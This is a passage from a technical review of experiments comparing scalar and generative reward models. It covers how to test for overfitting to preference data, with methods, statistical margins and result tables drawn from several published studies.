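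Finally, the test pairs must be new. When one prompt yields several overlapping pairs, as in the InstructGPT data, a random split will often put some in the training set and others in the test set. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) instead splits its data by user, so that a reward model cannot learn a person's preferences in training and use them in the test. Any overlap helps the arm that memorises more, which hides the overfitting the experiment is meant to measure. The test responses should also come from models unrelated to those being compared, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. This bias may differ between arms even when they share a base model.

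### Accuracy over epochs and data sizes

The simplest test measures accuracy on the training pairs, on held-out pairs from the same source, and on pairs from other sources, over several epochs and training set sizes. One-epoch runs are realistic but may end before overfitting begins. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in its scalar reward model during a second epoch on the same data. An experiment on overfitting has to deliberately train that long, and it should also record held-out loss.

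Varying the amount of data helps separate a head start from a lasting difference. With 1,000 pairs, an answer-only model still has most of the untrained judge's skill, whereas a scalar model has barely learned to use its new layer. If the gap between them closes by 100,000 pairs, the scalar model just needed more data. A gap that remains when both have the same in-distribution accuracy is better evidence that they learn different things from the same preferences.

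### Deliberately flipped labels

To measure directly how much a model fits noise, the experimenter swaps the preferred and rejected responses in, for example, 20% of the training pairs and records which ones. After each epoch, the experimenter checks how often the model chooses the response that the false label favours. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tracks this share in small classification networks, along with the share of flipped examples on which the network still gives the original answer. In those networks, accuracy on clean test data peaked before memorisation set in, which is another reason to train for longer than a developer would.

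The raw share of false labels that a model reproduces needs correcting for the model's ordinary errors. A model with 75% held-out accuracy is wrong on a quarter of unseen pairs, so it would agree with about a quarter of the false labels without memorising any. If it reproduces 40% of them, the excess is about 15 points.

Held-out accuracy is a poor substitute for this count. If 80% of annotators would prefer response A and a fifth of labels are flipped at random, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75, but a model that learns the new probability still ranks the pair correctly. Consistent with this, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy hardly changes until 30–40% of labels are flipped. A test against clean labels is still worth running after several epochs of training; *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used five.

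Random flips also differ from real mistakes, which are likely to cluster on close calls. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports separate tests that flip only the clearest 30% of pairs or only the closest 30%. Flipping the closest pairs is more realistic, and those errors are harder for a model to detect.

### A planted shortcut, then reversed

Natural shortcuts are hard to test because changing them can also change quality. For example, lengthening a bad answer may improve it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) state in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that in a proper test, the features that make a response good must have the same distribution as in training, while the shortcut must no longer track the label. A planted cue can meet this condition by design. *RRM* added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the preferred responses in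 its training data, then inserted it into test responses regardless of quality.

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), which concerns multiple-choice questions, provides a useful way to score such a test. It compares versions of the same items in which the cue is either absent or attached to a wrong answer:

gap = accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the cue on the wrong answer

When a reward model falls from 80% to 62%, some of the 18-point gap may have nothing to do with training, since the model might favor the prefix cue anyway. Each arm therefore needs a control, an otherwise identical model trained on data without the cue. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes this control in similar experiments on sentiment classification.

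The choice of planted cue can determine which model appears to overfit less. A meaningless prefix is hard to justify in a written rationale, so testing only that cue may make the reasoning model look better. It may not have the same advantage with a confident tone or an extra summary, which are easy to present as strengths. The experiment should plant one cue of each kind, in separate runs.

### The policy under an independent evaluator

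Ranking accuracy is not a substitute for measuring policy quality. Wang and colleagues found that a generative model had a clear advantage in ranking but only a marginal one in reinforcement learning, although both reward models had the same backbone and training pairs. The stronger claim, that generative reward models also lead to better policies, needs its own test with best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

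The experimenter plots the policy's score under the reference evaluator against its distance from the original policy, usually measured as KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing among 64 responses corresponds to about 3.2. Comparing the arms at equal KL matters because a weak or noisy reward may move the policy less, and a policy that has hardly moved has had little chance to exploit anything.

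Both models should also use the same form of reward. *GRAM* suggests that rewarding a response for beating a reference may itself help reinforcement learning. The scalar model can use this form too, with σ(r(response) − r(reference)) as the reward.

The evaluator must be independent of all four arms. *GRAM* trained its evaluator on separate preference data, but it was a scalar model built on Llama. Such an evaluator may share the scalar arm's mistakes and overrate a policy that exploits them. Using one scalar and one generative evaluator, both checked against human judgments on a sample of responses, would reduce this risk.

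### Why a drop between two test sets is hard to interpret

Many papers infer overfitting from a fall in accuracy between benchmarks. *PaTaRM* bases its charge of overfitting on a scalar model that does well on RewardBench and poorly on RM-Bench, another public test. A harder test would produce the same pattern. Consider these invented results:

| Model | First test | Second test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
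| Untrained judge | 78 | 64 | 14 |
| Scalar | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Answer-only | 76 | 64 | 12 |

The scalar model has the largest drop and the highest accuracy on both tests. The untrained judge drops by 14 points even though it cannot have overfitted preferences it never trained on, so test difficulty could account for nearly all of the scalar model's drop. The size of a drop also depends on where it starts, since losing five points doubles the errors at 95% accuracy but raises them by an eighth at 60%. Comparing the models on the same test avoids most of these problems.

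Verhoeven and colleagues avoid the second test set. They trained 25 scalar models on overlapping subsets of the data, with each preference pair in 20 subsets and absent from five. For every pair, they took the average probability that models trained on it gave to the right choice, then subtracted the average from models that had not seen it. A result of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 means training on the pair raised the probability by 0.3. A hard pair lowers both averages, so the subtraction helps account for difficulty. They also report the two averages separately, because 0.95 − 0.90 and 0.15 − 0.10 give the same difference. Repeating this for the other three arms would take 75 more training runs, but it would be the most direct measure of memorisation.

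### How large a difference has to be

At 80% accuracy on 3,000 pairs, the standard error of one model's accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 3,000) = 0.0073, or 0.73 points

The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two independent models is √2 times that of a single model, or 1.03 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2 points. The margin is about 3.5 points with 1,000 pairs, the size of *GRAM*'s in-distribution test, and about 5.5 points for a benchmark category with 400 pairs.

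Two reward models tested on the same pairs tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their results are not fully independent. Only the pairs that exactly one model gets right affect the difference between their scores. If these make up 15% of the 3,000 pairs, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.4 points. McNemar's test, which Wu used, compares the models on only these pairs, but it requires the verdicts on individual pairs, which few papers publish.

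Neither calculation includes variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same arm differ with a standard deviation of one point, the margin for a comparison of single runs grows from 2 to about 3.4 points, and a larger test set does not reduce this variation. Five runs per arm reduce the margin to about 2.4 points. Reasoning models' verdicts also vary from one sample to the next. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, found that 6–9% of verdicts flipped when the same judge was rerun on the same input. Flips in both directions largely cancel, so a flip rate of 8% would typically move accuracy on 3,000 pairs by only half a point.

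Before training, the experimenter should write down which results would count for and against the claim that generative reward models overfit less. The criteria below apply separately to the comparison of joint scalar with answer-only, which tests the effect of the written verdict, and to the comparison of answer-only with reasoning. A difference within the margin is inconclusive unless the margin is narrow enough to rule out any practically important advantage.

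| Measurement | For the claim | Against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over epochs and data sizes | at equal in-distribution accuracy, the later arm is more accurate on new data, and its lead persists with more training | the arms lie on the same curve, or the later arm is less accurate on new data |
| Flipped labels | the later arm reproduces fewer false labels when both fit the correct ones equally well | it reproduces as many or more |
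| Planted shortcut | the later arm has a smaller gap for both kinds of cue | its gap is as large or larger |
| Policy quality | at equal KL, the later arm's policy scores higher under the evaluator and declines later or less | its policy scores no better, or declines sooner |

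## Comparisons on the same preference data

Several research groups have trained scalar and generative reward models from the same base model on the same preference pairs. In most of these experiments, the generative model ranks more pairs correctly when they come from outside the training source. On held-out pairs from the training source, the generative model has done worse in some experiments, about as well in others and better in a few. None of the experiments includes every arm and control described above, so each cannot rule out some explanations for its results.

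### Training on general chat preferences

Mahan and colleagues trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 preference pairs for general instructions. They tested the models on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, whose four categories are ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They trained their main reasoning model with DPO on its own judgments. The table gives accuracy in percent, based on a majority vote over 32 samples for the generative models.

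| Model | UltraFeedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, letter only | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| Untrained judge, with reasoning | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Scalar | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| PairRM | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| Answer-only | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Reasoning | 73.9 | 81.9 |

The four trained models learned UltraFeedback about equally well, as the claim requires for a comparison on new data. The answer-only model did better on RewardBench than the scalar model. It also beat PairRM, which takes both responses as input too, so having the second response probably doesn't explain its whole lead over the scalar model.

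Most of the reasoning model's further lead comes from safety, where it scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning (PairRM) scored 81.8%. It was roughly level with the answer-only model on both kinds of chat and on reasoning. If the overall score weights the four categories equally, safety accounts for at least 2.3 of the 3 points between the reasoning and answer-only models. This may be because writing about a harmful request draws on the base model's safety training, which a bare verdict can bypass, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

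Before training, the base model did little better than chance on UltraFeedback when asked only for a letter. Training raised its accuracy by about 21 points there and by 18 points on RewardBench, so almost all of the improvement carried over. The reasoning judge started much higher and gained 6 points on UltraFeedback and 4 on RewardBench.

These numbers fit poorly with the idea that an answer-only model generalises well because its output layer already turns a judgment into a good choice. However, the letter-only score may understate how well the base model can distinguish good responses from bad ones. A judge that nearly always answers "A" is right about half the time, even if its hidden states separate the two well, and a little training can correct that bias.

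### Training only on mathematics, code and logic

The second dataset, UltraInteract, is much narrower and contains multi-turn attempts at math, code and logic problems. Mahan and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on it and split RewardBench into its reasoning category and everything else.

On in-distribution pairs, the scalar models ranked about 94% correctly, compared with 90.2% for the reasoning model and 68.8% for the untrained reasoning judge. The scalar models lost that lead on RewardBench's reasoning category, where the reasoning model ranked 87.2% of the pairs correctly, the untrained reasoning judge 76.6% and the answer-only model 70.8%, while the Bradley-Terry scalar model did worse than chance.

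A model that has learned nothing useful should get about half the pairs right. The scalar model scored below that, so it had probably learned a pattern that matched the labels in UltraInteract but favored the wrong responses on RewardBench. The paper doesn't identify the pattern. Test difficulty can't explain the low score, because the same base model got three quarters of these pairs right without further training. This is the section's clearest case of a scalar model learning something that holds only in its training source, though it comes from a single run on an unusually narrow dataset.

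On these pairs, the answer-only model beat the Bradley-Terry model by more than 20 points, and the reasoning model beat the answer-only model by another 16. The answer-only model scored below the untrained reasoning judge, but that judge is the wrong baseline for a model that doesn't reason. The letter-only judge scored just 60.6% on RewardBench overall, so training on UltraInteract may well have improved the answer-only model on these pairs.

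Outside the reasoning category, the trained reasoning model scored 75.0%, below the untrained judge's 78.0%. Training had raised the score by more than 10 points on subjects close to the training data and lowered it by 3 points elsewhere. Some of the loss may be chance, because RewardBench has only about 3,000 pairs and the margin of error on part of it is more than 2 points. But overfitting to a narrow source would also produce a loss on unrelated subjects. The scalar models had more trouble with these categories, so the results suggest that writing a rationale reduces overfitting without removing it.

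### How much of the lead comes from voting

Mahan and colleagues split each dataset into thirds and trained the reasoning model in three rounds, using judgments sampled from a new third each time. They report accuracy for each round with one sample and with the 32-sample vote.

| Training data and round | Held-out pairs, one sample | Held-out pairs, vote | RewardBench, one sample | RewardBench, vote |
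|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 1 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 2 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 3 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| UltraInteract, 1 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 73.1 | 78.0 |
| UltraInteract, 2 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| UltraInteract, 3 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 79.2 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the reasoning model was about as accurate on RewardBench with a single judgment as the answer-only model, which scored 78.9%. It led by 3 points only when it voted across 32 written rationales for each comparison. Being able to gain from a vote is a real advantage, but the experiment gave the scalar model no comparable extra computation.

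Voting explains less of the result for UltraInteract. It added about 5 points on RewardBench as a whole. If it added as much in the reasoning category, a single judgment would be right about 82% of the time there, still 11 points above the answer-only model. The value of reasoning seems to depend on the training data. A single rationale made a large difference with a narrow dataset, but no measurable difference to overall accuracy on new data with broad chat preferences.

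The last two rows also weakly suggest that the reasoning model overfit. Between the second and third rounds, its single-sample accuracy rose by 0.9 points on held-out UltraInteract pairs but fell by 1.9 points on RewardBench. The fall is within the margin of error.

### Scalar and answer-only models trained on 400,000 pairs

*GRAM* better isolates the effect of writing the verdict as text, because its plain generative model writes no rationale. The experiment used two Llama base models and 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table also includes two scalar variants, one with a frozen backbone and one with the text-generation loss of Yang and colleagues. It also includes the full GRAM model, which adds a separate pre-training stage and label smoothing.

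| Base model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B | scalar, frozen | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| 8B | scalar, regularised | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| 8B | answer-only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 8B | full GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| 3B | scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B | scalar, frozen | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
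| 3B | scalar, regularised | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| 3B | answer-only | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| 3B | full GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

At both 3 and 8 billion parameters, the plain answer-only model scored lower than the plain scalar model on the training source but about 6 points higher on RewardBench. It led in all four RewardBench categories at both sizes. Its lead ranged from 4.7 points on safety to 7.9 on ordinary chat at 8 billion parameters, and from 1.3 points on ordinary chat to 10.0 on reasoning at 3 billion.

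The results on HHH-Alignment are less consistent. The 8-billion-parameter answer-only model beat the scalar model by 4.3 points, but the smaller one won by only 1.1, and only because it was 8.3 points better on honesty. It was 4.3 points worse than the scalar model on harmlessness and 0.6 worse on helpfulness.

The lead on RewardBench is nearly three times the margin of error. The in-distribution deficits of 2.5 and 3.0 points are less certain because they fall within that smaller test's margin of about 4 points. *GRAM* reports the same pattern in a preliminary experiment that trained models on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The answer-only model kept its advantage on RewardBench even with ten times as much data.

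Two confounds remain. There is no joint scalar arm, and only the answer-only model's scores average over both orders of the responses.

Regularisation helped the scalar model only at the larger size, where it closed much of the gap. The regularised scalar model trails the answer-only model by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 0.6 on HHH-Alignment, but it is 5.9 points more accurate on the training source. It could be the better choice for a developer whose prompts resemble the training data.

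The full GRAM model leads on both new-data tests, but this does not show that its output format is responsible, because none of the scalar models had GRAM's pre-training on unlabelled pairs of responses. Removing that stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, which would put the 8-billion-parameter model at about 81%, close to the 80.7% of a plain answer-only model with label smoothing. A scalar head might benefit from the same pre-training. Testing this would require attaching one to the pre-trained network before fine-tuning on the labels.

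### Less overfitting or less fitting?

A model that is less accurate on its training source but more accurate on other sources may have just learned less from the preferences and kept more of what it had learned before, rather than resisted overfitting. If so, a developer could get the same result from a scalar model by stopping its training sooner.

*GRAM* discusses this concern and rejects it, arguing that a good reward model should do well both in distribution and out of distribution, and that the full GRAM model does. At 8 billion parameters, the full model beats the plain scalar model on both. But the full model has extra pre-training, so this result leaves the concern open for the plain answer-only model, which trails the scalar model in distribution at both sizes.

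The scalar variants in the table allow a rough comparison between models with similar in-distribution accuracy. At 8 billion parameters, the frozen scalar model reaches 66.6% and the answer-only model 66.8%, yet the answer-only model scores 5.1 points higher on RewardBench and 2.8 points higher on HHH-Alignment. At 3 billion, the closest match to the answer-only model (65.3%) is the regularised scalar model (65.6%), and the answer-only model scores 7.6 points higher on RewardBench and 4.8 points higher on HHH-Alignment.

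Among the scalar models, too, weaker fitting does not improve accuracy on new data. The three 3-billion-parameter versions reach 63.0%, 65.6% and 68.3% in distribution and 70.5%, 71.2% and 72.8% on RewardBench, so the version that fits its training source best also does best on new data. If the answer-only model led because it had learned less, at least one of the scalar versions that learned less should have improved too.

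This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but the variants only approximate a scalar model whose training was stopped early, because freezing the backbone limits what a model can learn and early stopping only shortens its training. Measuring accuracy at several points during training would give a better answer. The UltraFeedback results of Mahan and colleagues avoid the problem, because their scalar and answer-only models had about the same in-distribution accuracy after ordinary training, and the answer-only model was still better on RewardBench.

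Even if the advantage is real, the scalar models in *GRAM* did not overfit in the textbook sense. They were more accurate than the answer-only models on new pairs from Unified-Feedback, so they had learned regularities that hold across that dataset. Those regularities were less useful on other data.

*GRAM* also doesn't include an untrained judge based on the same Llama models, so it is hard to tell how much of the answer-only model's accuracy on new data came from training on the preferences. Mahan and colleagues' letter-only score of 60.6% for the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model suggests that much of it did, although they used a different prompt.

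### Reasoning models can also fit the training source better

Not all generative models have the in-distribution deficit. Ye and colleagues trained scalar and reasoning models from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 120,000 pairs for text creation and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same sources.

| Model | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
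| Untrained judge, with reasoning | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Scalar | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Joint scalar | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |
| Reasoning | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

The 3-point lead on text creation is statistically significant, while the differences on mathematics and code are negligible. Ye and colleagues did not test these scalar models on data from other sources, so the experiment shows only that a reasoning model can match or beat a scalar one on data from the source they were trained on. If the reasoning model also generalises better, the reason cannot be that it fits the training source less well.

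Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared answer-only and reasoning models at five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their data came from LitBench, which pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as preferred. They trained a 32-billion-parameter answer-only model on these votes, used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs, and trained the smaller models on the new labels. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the reasoning model was more accurate than the answer-only model at every size. Voting over 5 or 16 samples added only modest gains.

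The training method differed as well, since the answer-only models imitated the correct verdict while the reasoning models learned through GRPO. How much the method can matter is clear from the results for four versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Training of the reasoning model | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| STaR | 60.7 |
| Imitating rationales from the 32-billion-parameter model | 64.7 |
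| GRPO | 83.2 |

STaR had barely any effect here or in Mahan and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, where their STaR model scored 67.4%, no better than the untrained judge. A reasoning model's low in-distribution score can therefore come from a weak training method, so it isn't good evidence that the model resists overfitting. The 4-point deficit on UltraInteract may have the same cause, at least in part.

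Raychev and colleagues did not compare their models with a scalar reward head or test them on pairs from another source. Their labels also came from a model, so they are probably more consistent than human votes and contain fewer contradictions to memorise. The accuracy of the reasoning models therefore shows how well they reproduce another model's preferences, not whether reasoning protects against bad labels.

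Wang and colleagues, from the group behind *GRAM*, trained a scalar model and a reasoning model from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 labelled preference examples. The reasoning model scored much higher on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But each example in HelpSteer3 includes written feedback and a comparison by human annotators, and only the reasoning model learned from these texts. Wang and colleagues say they withheld them from the scalar model to keep the comparison fair. Both models had the same labels, but the reasoning model had more information about why annotators preferred a response, which may explain part of its lead.

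### Results that favour a scalar head, and a failed attempt

In at least one comparison, however, the scalar model ranked responses markedly better than the generative one. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) starts both models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and gives them exactly the same preceding text. It measures ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

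This is a more direct test of the output format than most, because both models work from the same text. But it measures ranking quality, and a better ranking doesn't by itself show which model overfits less. The paper also proposes a hybrid in which a language model writes reasoning and a scalar head turns it into a score, with both parts trained together. The hybrid outperforms separate scalar and generative models on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. If other groups can reproduce this, a reward model could get the benefits of reasoning on new data while still giving its verdict as a scalar score.

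Work on checking solutions is more favourable to generative models. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) identifies two studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Khalifa and colleagues, that built both kinds of model on the same base. Generative models did better in several tests, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. When each model chose among 16 solutions to each grade-school mathematics problem, the scalar model chose correctly 91.0% of the time and the generative model 93.4%. A generative model can check such a solution step by step in its rationale, so these leads may not be the same size on preference data.

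*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained its scalar models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tried to train a generative model from the same base with reinforcement learning. This didn't work, so it switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a related model that already reasoned before answering. Its scalar and generative models therefore differ in base model and size as well as output format, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. Published comparisons can include only generative models that researchers managed to train, so they probably make the generative approach look more dependable than it would be for a developer starting from an arbitrary base model.

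## Experiments that change the written reasoning

When a reasoning model beats an answer-only model, the written reasoning may not be the cause. A stronger model may have written its training rationales, its training method may have been better, or it may benefit from computing hundreds of extra tokens before each verdict. Some experiments keep the base model and the preference pairs fixed and change only the rationales or how the model learns from them. In these experiments, the benefit of reasoning ranges from large to almost none depending on the training, and badly chosen rationales can leave a model less accurate on new data than before training.

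### Rationales from a writer who knows the answer

Mahan and colleagues' best reasoning model learned from its own judgments, both right and wrong. They trained another model to imitate rationales whose writer had already seen the label. This second method yields a rationale for every preference pair, including those that STaR would discard because the model keeps getting them wrong.

On held-out pairs, this model matched the best reasoning model after training on either UltraFeedback or UltraInteract. On RewardBench, it scored below the untrained judge in both cases. So writing a rationale doesn't by itself prevent a model from overfitting to its training source.

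Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales were off-policy, meaning that the base model would have been unlikely to write them itself. The model can learn to reproduce such rationales on prompts it saw in training. On new prompts it may write different reasoning, and training has not taught it how to reach a verdict from that reasoning. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

Another possible cause is that the writer of the reasoning knows which response won. That writer can justify any of the annotators' quirks, and the reasoning model then learns those justifications.

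A second experiment is relevant to both explanations. A different model wrote the rationales for the first training round, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote its own in later rounds. Mahan and colleagues list three unlabelled results for each writer. These are probably from successive rounds, since the last result for the 8-billion-parameter writer equals the final STaR score given elsewhere in the paper. All scores are percentages from a vote over 32 samples.

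| Writer of the first rationales | Round | UltraFeedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (the model itself) | 1 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
| | 2 | 67.7 | 77.6 |
| | 3 | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| Llama 70B | 1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| | 2 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| | 3 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 62.9 | 69.6 |
| | 2 | 68.6 | 75.6 |
| | 3 | 71.7 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 for all training | | 62.6 | 70.5 |

The off-policy hypothesis is consistent with the GPT-4 results but not the 70-billion-parameter results. Training on GPT-4's rationales first lowered the model's accuracy below the untrained judge's on both tests (67.8% and 77.8%), and two rounds of training on the model's own rationales reversed the drop. In the 70-billion-parameter results, accuracy on RewardBench fell by almost 14 points over the same two rounds, when the model was supposedly returning to its own way of reasoning, while accuracy on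 UltraFeedback fell by less than one point. This may be a single failed run, since the table has no repeats.

GPT-4's rationales also lowered in-distribution accuracy, while rationales written with knowledge of the label raised it. So an unfamiliar style doesn't fully explain why the label-informed model did well in distribution and badly elsewhere. To settle the question, one writer could explain the same pairs twice, once with the label and once without.

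In this experiment, the best result did not depend on a stronger teacher. The best reasoning model had no outside teacher, and a model trained entirely on GPT-4's rationales did worse than one with no training.

### The training objective matters more than the presence of reasoning

In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) trained scalar, answer-only and reasoning models on the same preference pairs. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: 20,000 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, about 14,400 on instruction following and about 16,300 on mathematics. Every generative model gave a single judgment, without voting. The test pairs come from the same tasks as the training pairs, so the results don't show how well the models generalise to other tasks.

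Their own reasoning model reads one response, writes an assessment and then answers whether the response is good. Its score p is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several sampled assessments. The preference probability is

P(preferred beats rejected) = p_preferred / (p_preferred + p_rejected)

This equals σ(log p_preferred − log p_rejected), so it is the Bradley-Terry model with log p as the reward. The gradient of the loss is

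−[p_rejected / (p_preferred + p_rejected)] × (∇ log p_preferred − ∇ log p_rejected)

The factor in square brackets is the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. The same probability scales each update of an ordinary scalar model. The factor is 0.33 when the preferred response scores 0.6 and the rejected one 0.3, but only 0.1 when the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so a pair that the model ranks confidently has less influence on training. The same gradient trains the written assessments. For the preferred response, it makes an assessment more probable in proportion to the probability of "Yes" that follows it, and for the rejected response, it makes assessments that lead to "Yes" less probable.

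The table gives accuracy in percent for the models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. BTPO is the method just described. The GRPO model reads both responses together and receives a reward for naming the preferred one.

| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer-only | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning, GRPO | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
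| Reasoning, BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

BTPO beat the scalar model on all three datasets with all four base models, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. Most of these leads are within the margin of error for tests of 800 to 1,000 pairs, but BTPO would be unlikely to lead every time by chance alone. The answer-only model lost to the scalar model on instruction following and mathematics with every base model. Its scores of 50% to 53% on instruction following look more like failed training than resistance to overfitting.

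The GRPO model also did badly. Feng and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for two reasoning judges from 2025, RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Model, which use the same kind of reward. They also tested RM-R1's released 7-billion-parameter model, which had also learned from prepared rationales. It scored 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 55.0% on mathematics, and further training on the three datasets hardly changed these scores. A scalar model built on the same Qwen base scored 67.9%, 58.7% and 84.5%. This comparison is unequal because the released RM-R1 model was originally trained on different data.

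Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the GRPO reward, which they say weights every pair equally, so training overfits pairs the model has already learned. This is only partly right, because GRPO gives no weight to a pair once all sampled judgments on it agree. GRPO can also work well on preferences, and Raychev and colleagues' story judge gained more than 20 points from it. The failure here may come from the setup, which used fairly small models and skipped the usual imitation stage before reinforcement learning.

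Two further tests, both on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, help separate the effect of reasoning from that of training. In one, Feng and colleagues gave the scalar model assessments written by the untrained base model. Accuracy changed by −0.1, +0.9 and +0.9 points on the three datasets, so reading a rationale made almost no difference. In the other, they trained the reasoning model without the factor in square brackets. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 81.6% to 62.1%, below the scalar model's 77.2%, although it still wrote an assessment before every score. The result of comparing a scalar head with a single reasoning recipe therefore depends as much on the recipe as on reasoning.

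### Switching reasoning off in a trained model

Researchers can also train one model and test it with and without a rationale. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-14B and public preference data for chat, code and mathematics. Its models give an immediate verdict and can then write a short reflection and a final verdict. The paper tests them on RewardBench, on RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge notices small differences in content despite differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which contains hard problems with objectively correct answers.

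| Training | Reflection at test time | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 81.9 | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| None | yes | 83.3 | 73.2 | 65.0 |
| Imitation of verdicts | no | 90.6 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Imitation of verdicts | yes | 90.5 | 72.7 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | no | 91.2 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 90.0 | 84.0 | 74.2 |

On RM-Bench, GRPO made the immediate verdict 10.8 points more accurate than the imitation model's, and writing a reflection then added only half a point. On JudgeBench, GRPO did not improve the immediate verdict, but writing a reflection added 11.3 points. This makes sense if many JudgeBench problems must be solved before a judge can tell which answer is right.

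The full CAMEL model helps explain the RM-Bench result. To teach it to correct itself, Zhu and colleagues fixed its first verdict during training, once as A and once as B for every pair, so the model received no training on the first verdict at this stage. Its immediate verdict scored only 74.8% on RM-Bench, and reflection added 9.4 points. The simpler GRPO model probably did so well without reflection because training had improved its first verdict directly. If so, an experiment that uses reinforcement learning only in the reasoning arm will overstate the benefit of reasoning, because an answer-only model could have made the same gain.

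The fixed verdicts made almost no difference to overall accuracy, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as crucial. When both models always write a reflection, the full model averages 82.9% over the three benchmarks and the simpler GRPO model averages 82.7%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, ran a similar comparison with smaller Qwen3 models and 20,000 pairs from the same kinds of sources. They first trained each model to give an immediate verdict, then used GRPO to train its reasoning, which they switch on by adding the word "tie" to the prompt. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

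| Training | Reasoning at test time | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdicts only | no | 87.8 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| GRPO only | yes | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
| Both | no | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.1 |
| Both | yes | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

With both kinds of training, reasoning raised accuracy by 4.4 points on RewardBench, 8.0 on RM-Bench and 7.3 on JudgeBench. Much of this gain depended on the earlier answer-only training. Without it, the reasoning model was no better than the answer-only model on RewardBench and led by 3.3 points on RM-Bench. GRPO barely changed the immediate verdict, which is expected because the added word makes the model skip that verdict during training. The experiment does not show whether an answer-only model would have caught up with its own reinforcement learning.

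The 8-billion-parameter model took about 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to give a reasoned one, so the two used very different amounts of computation. Wu and colleagues do not report a comparison with an ensemble of answer-only models that uses as much time as the reasoned verdict.

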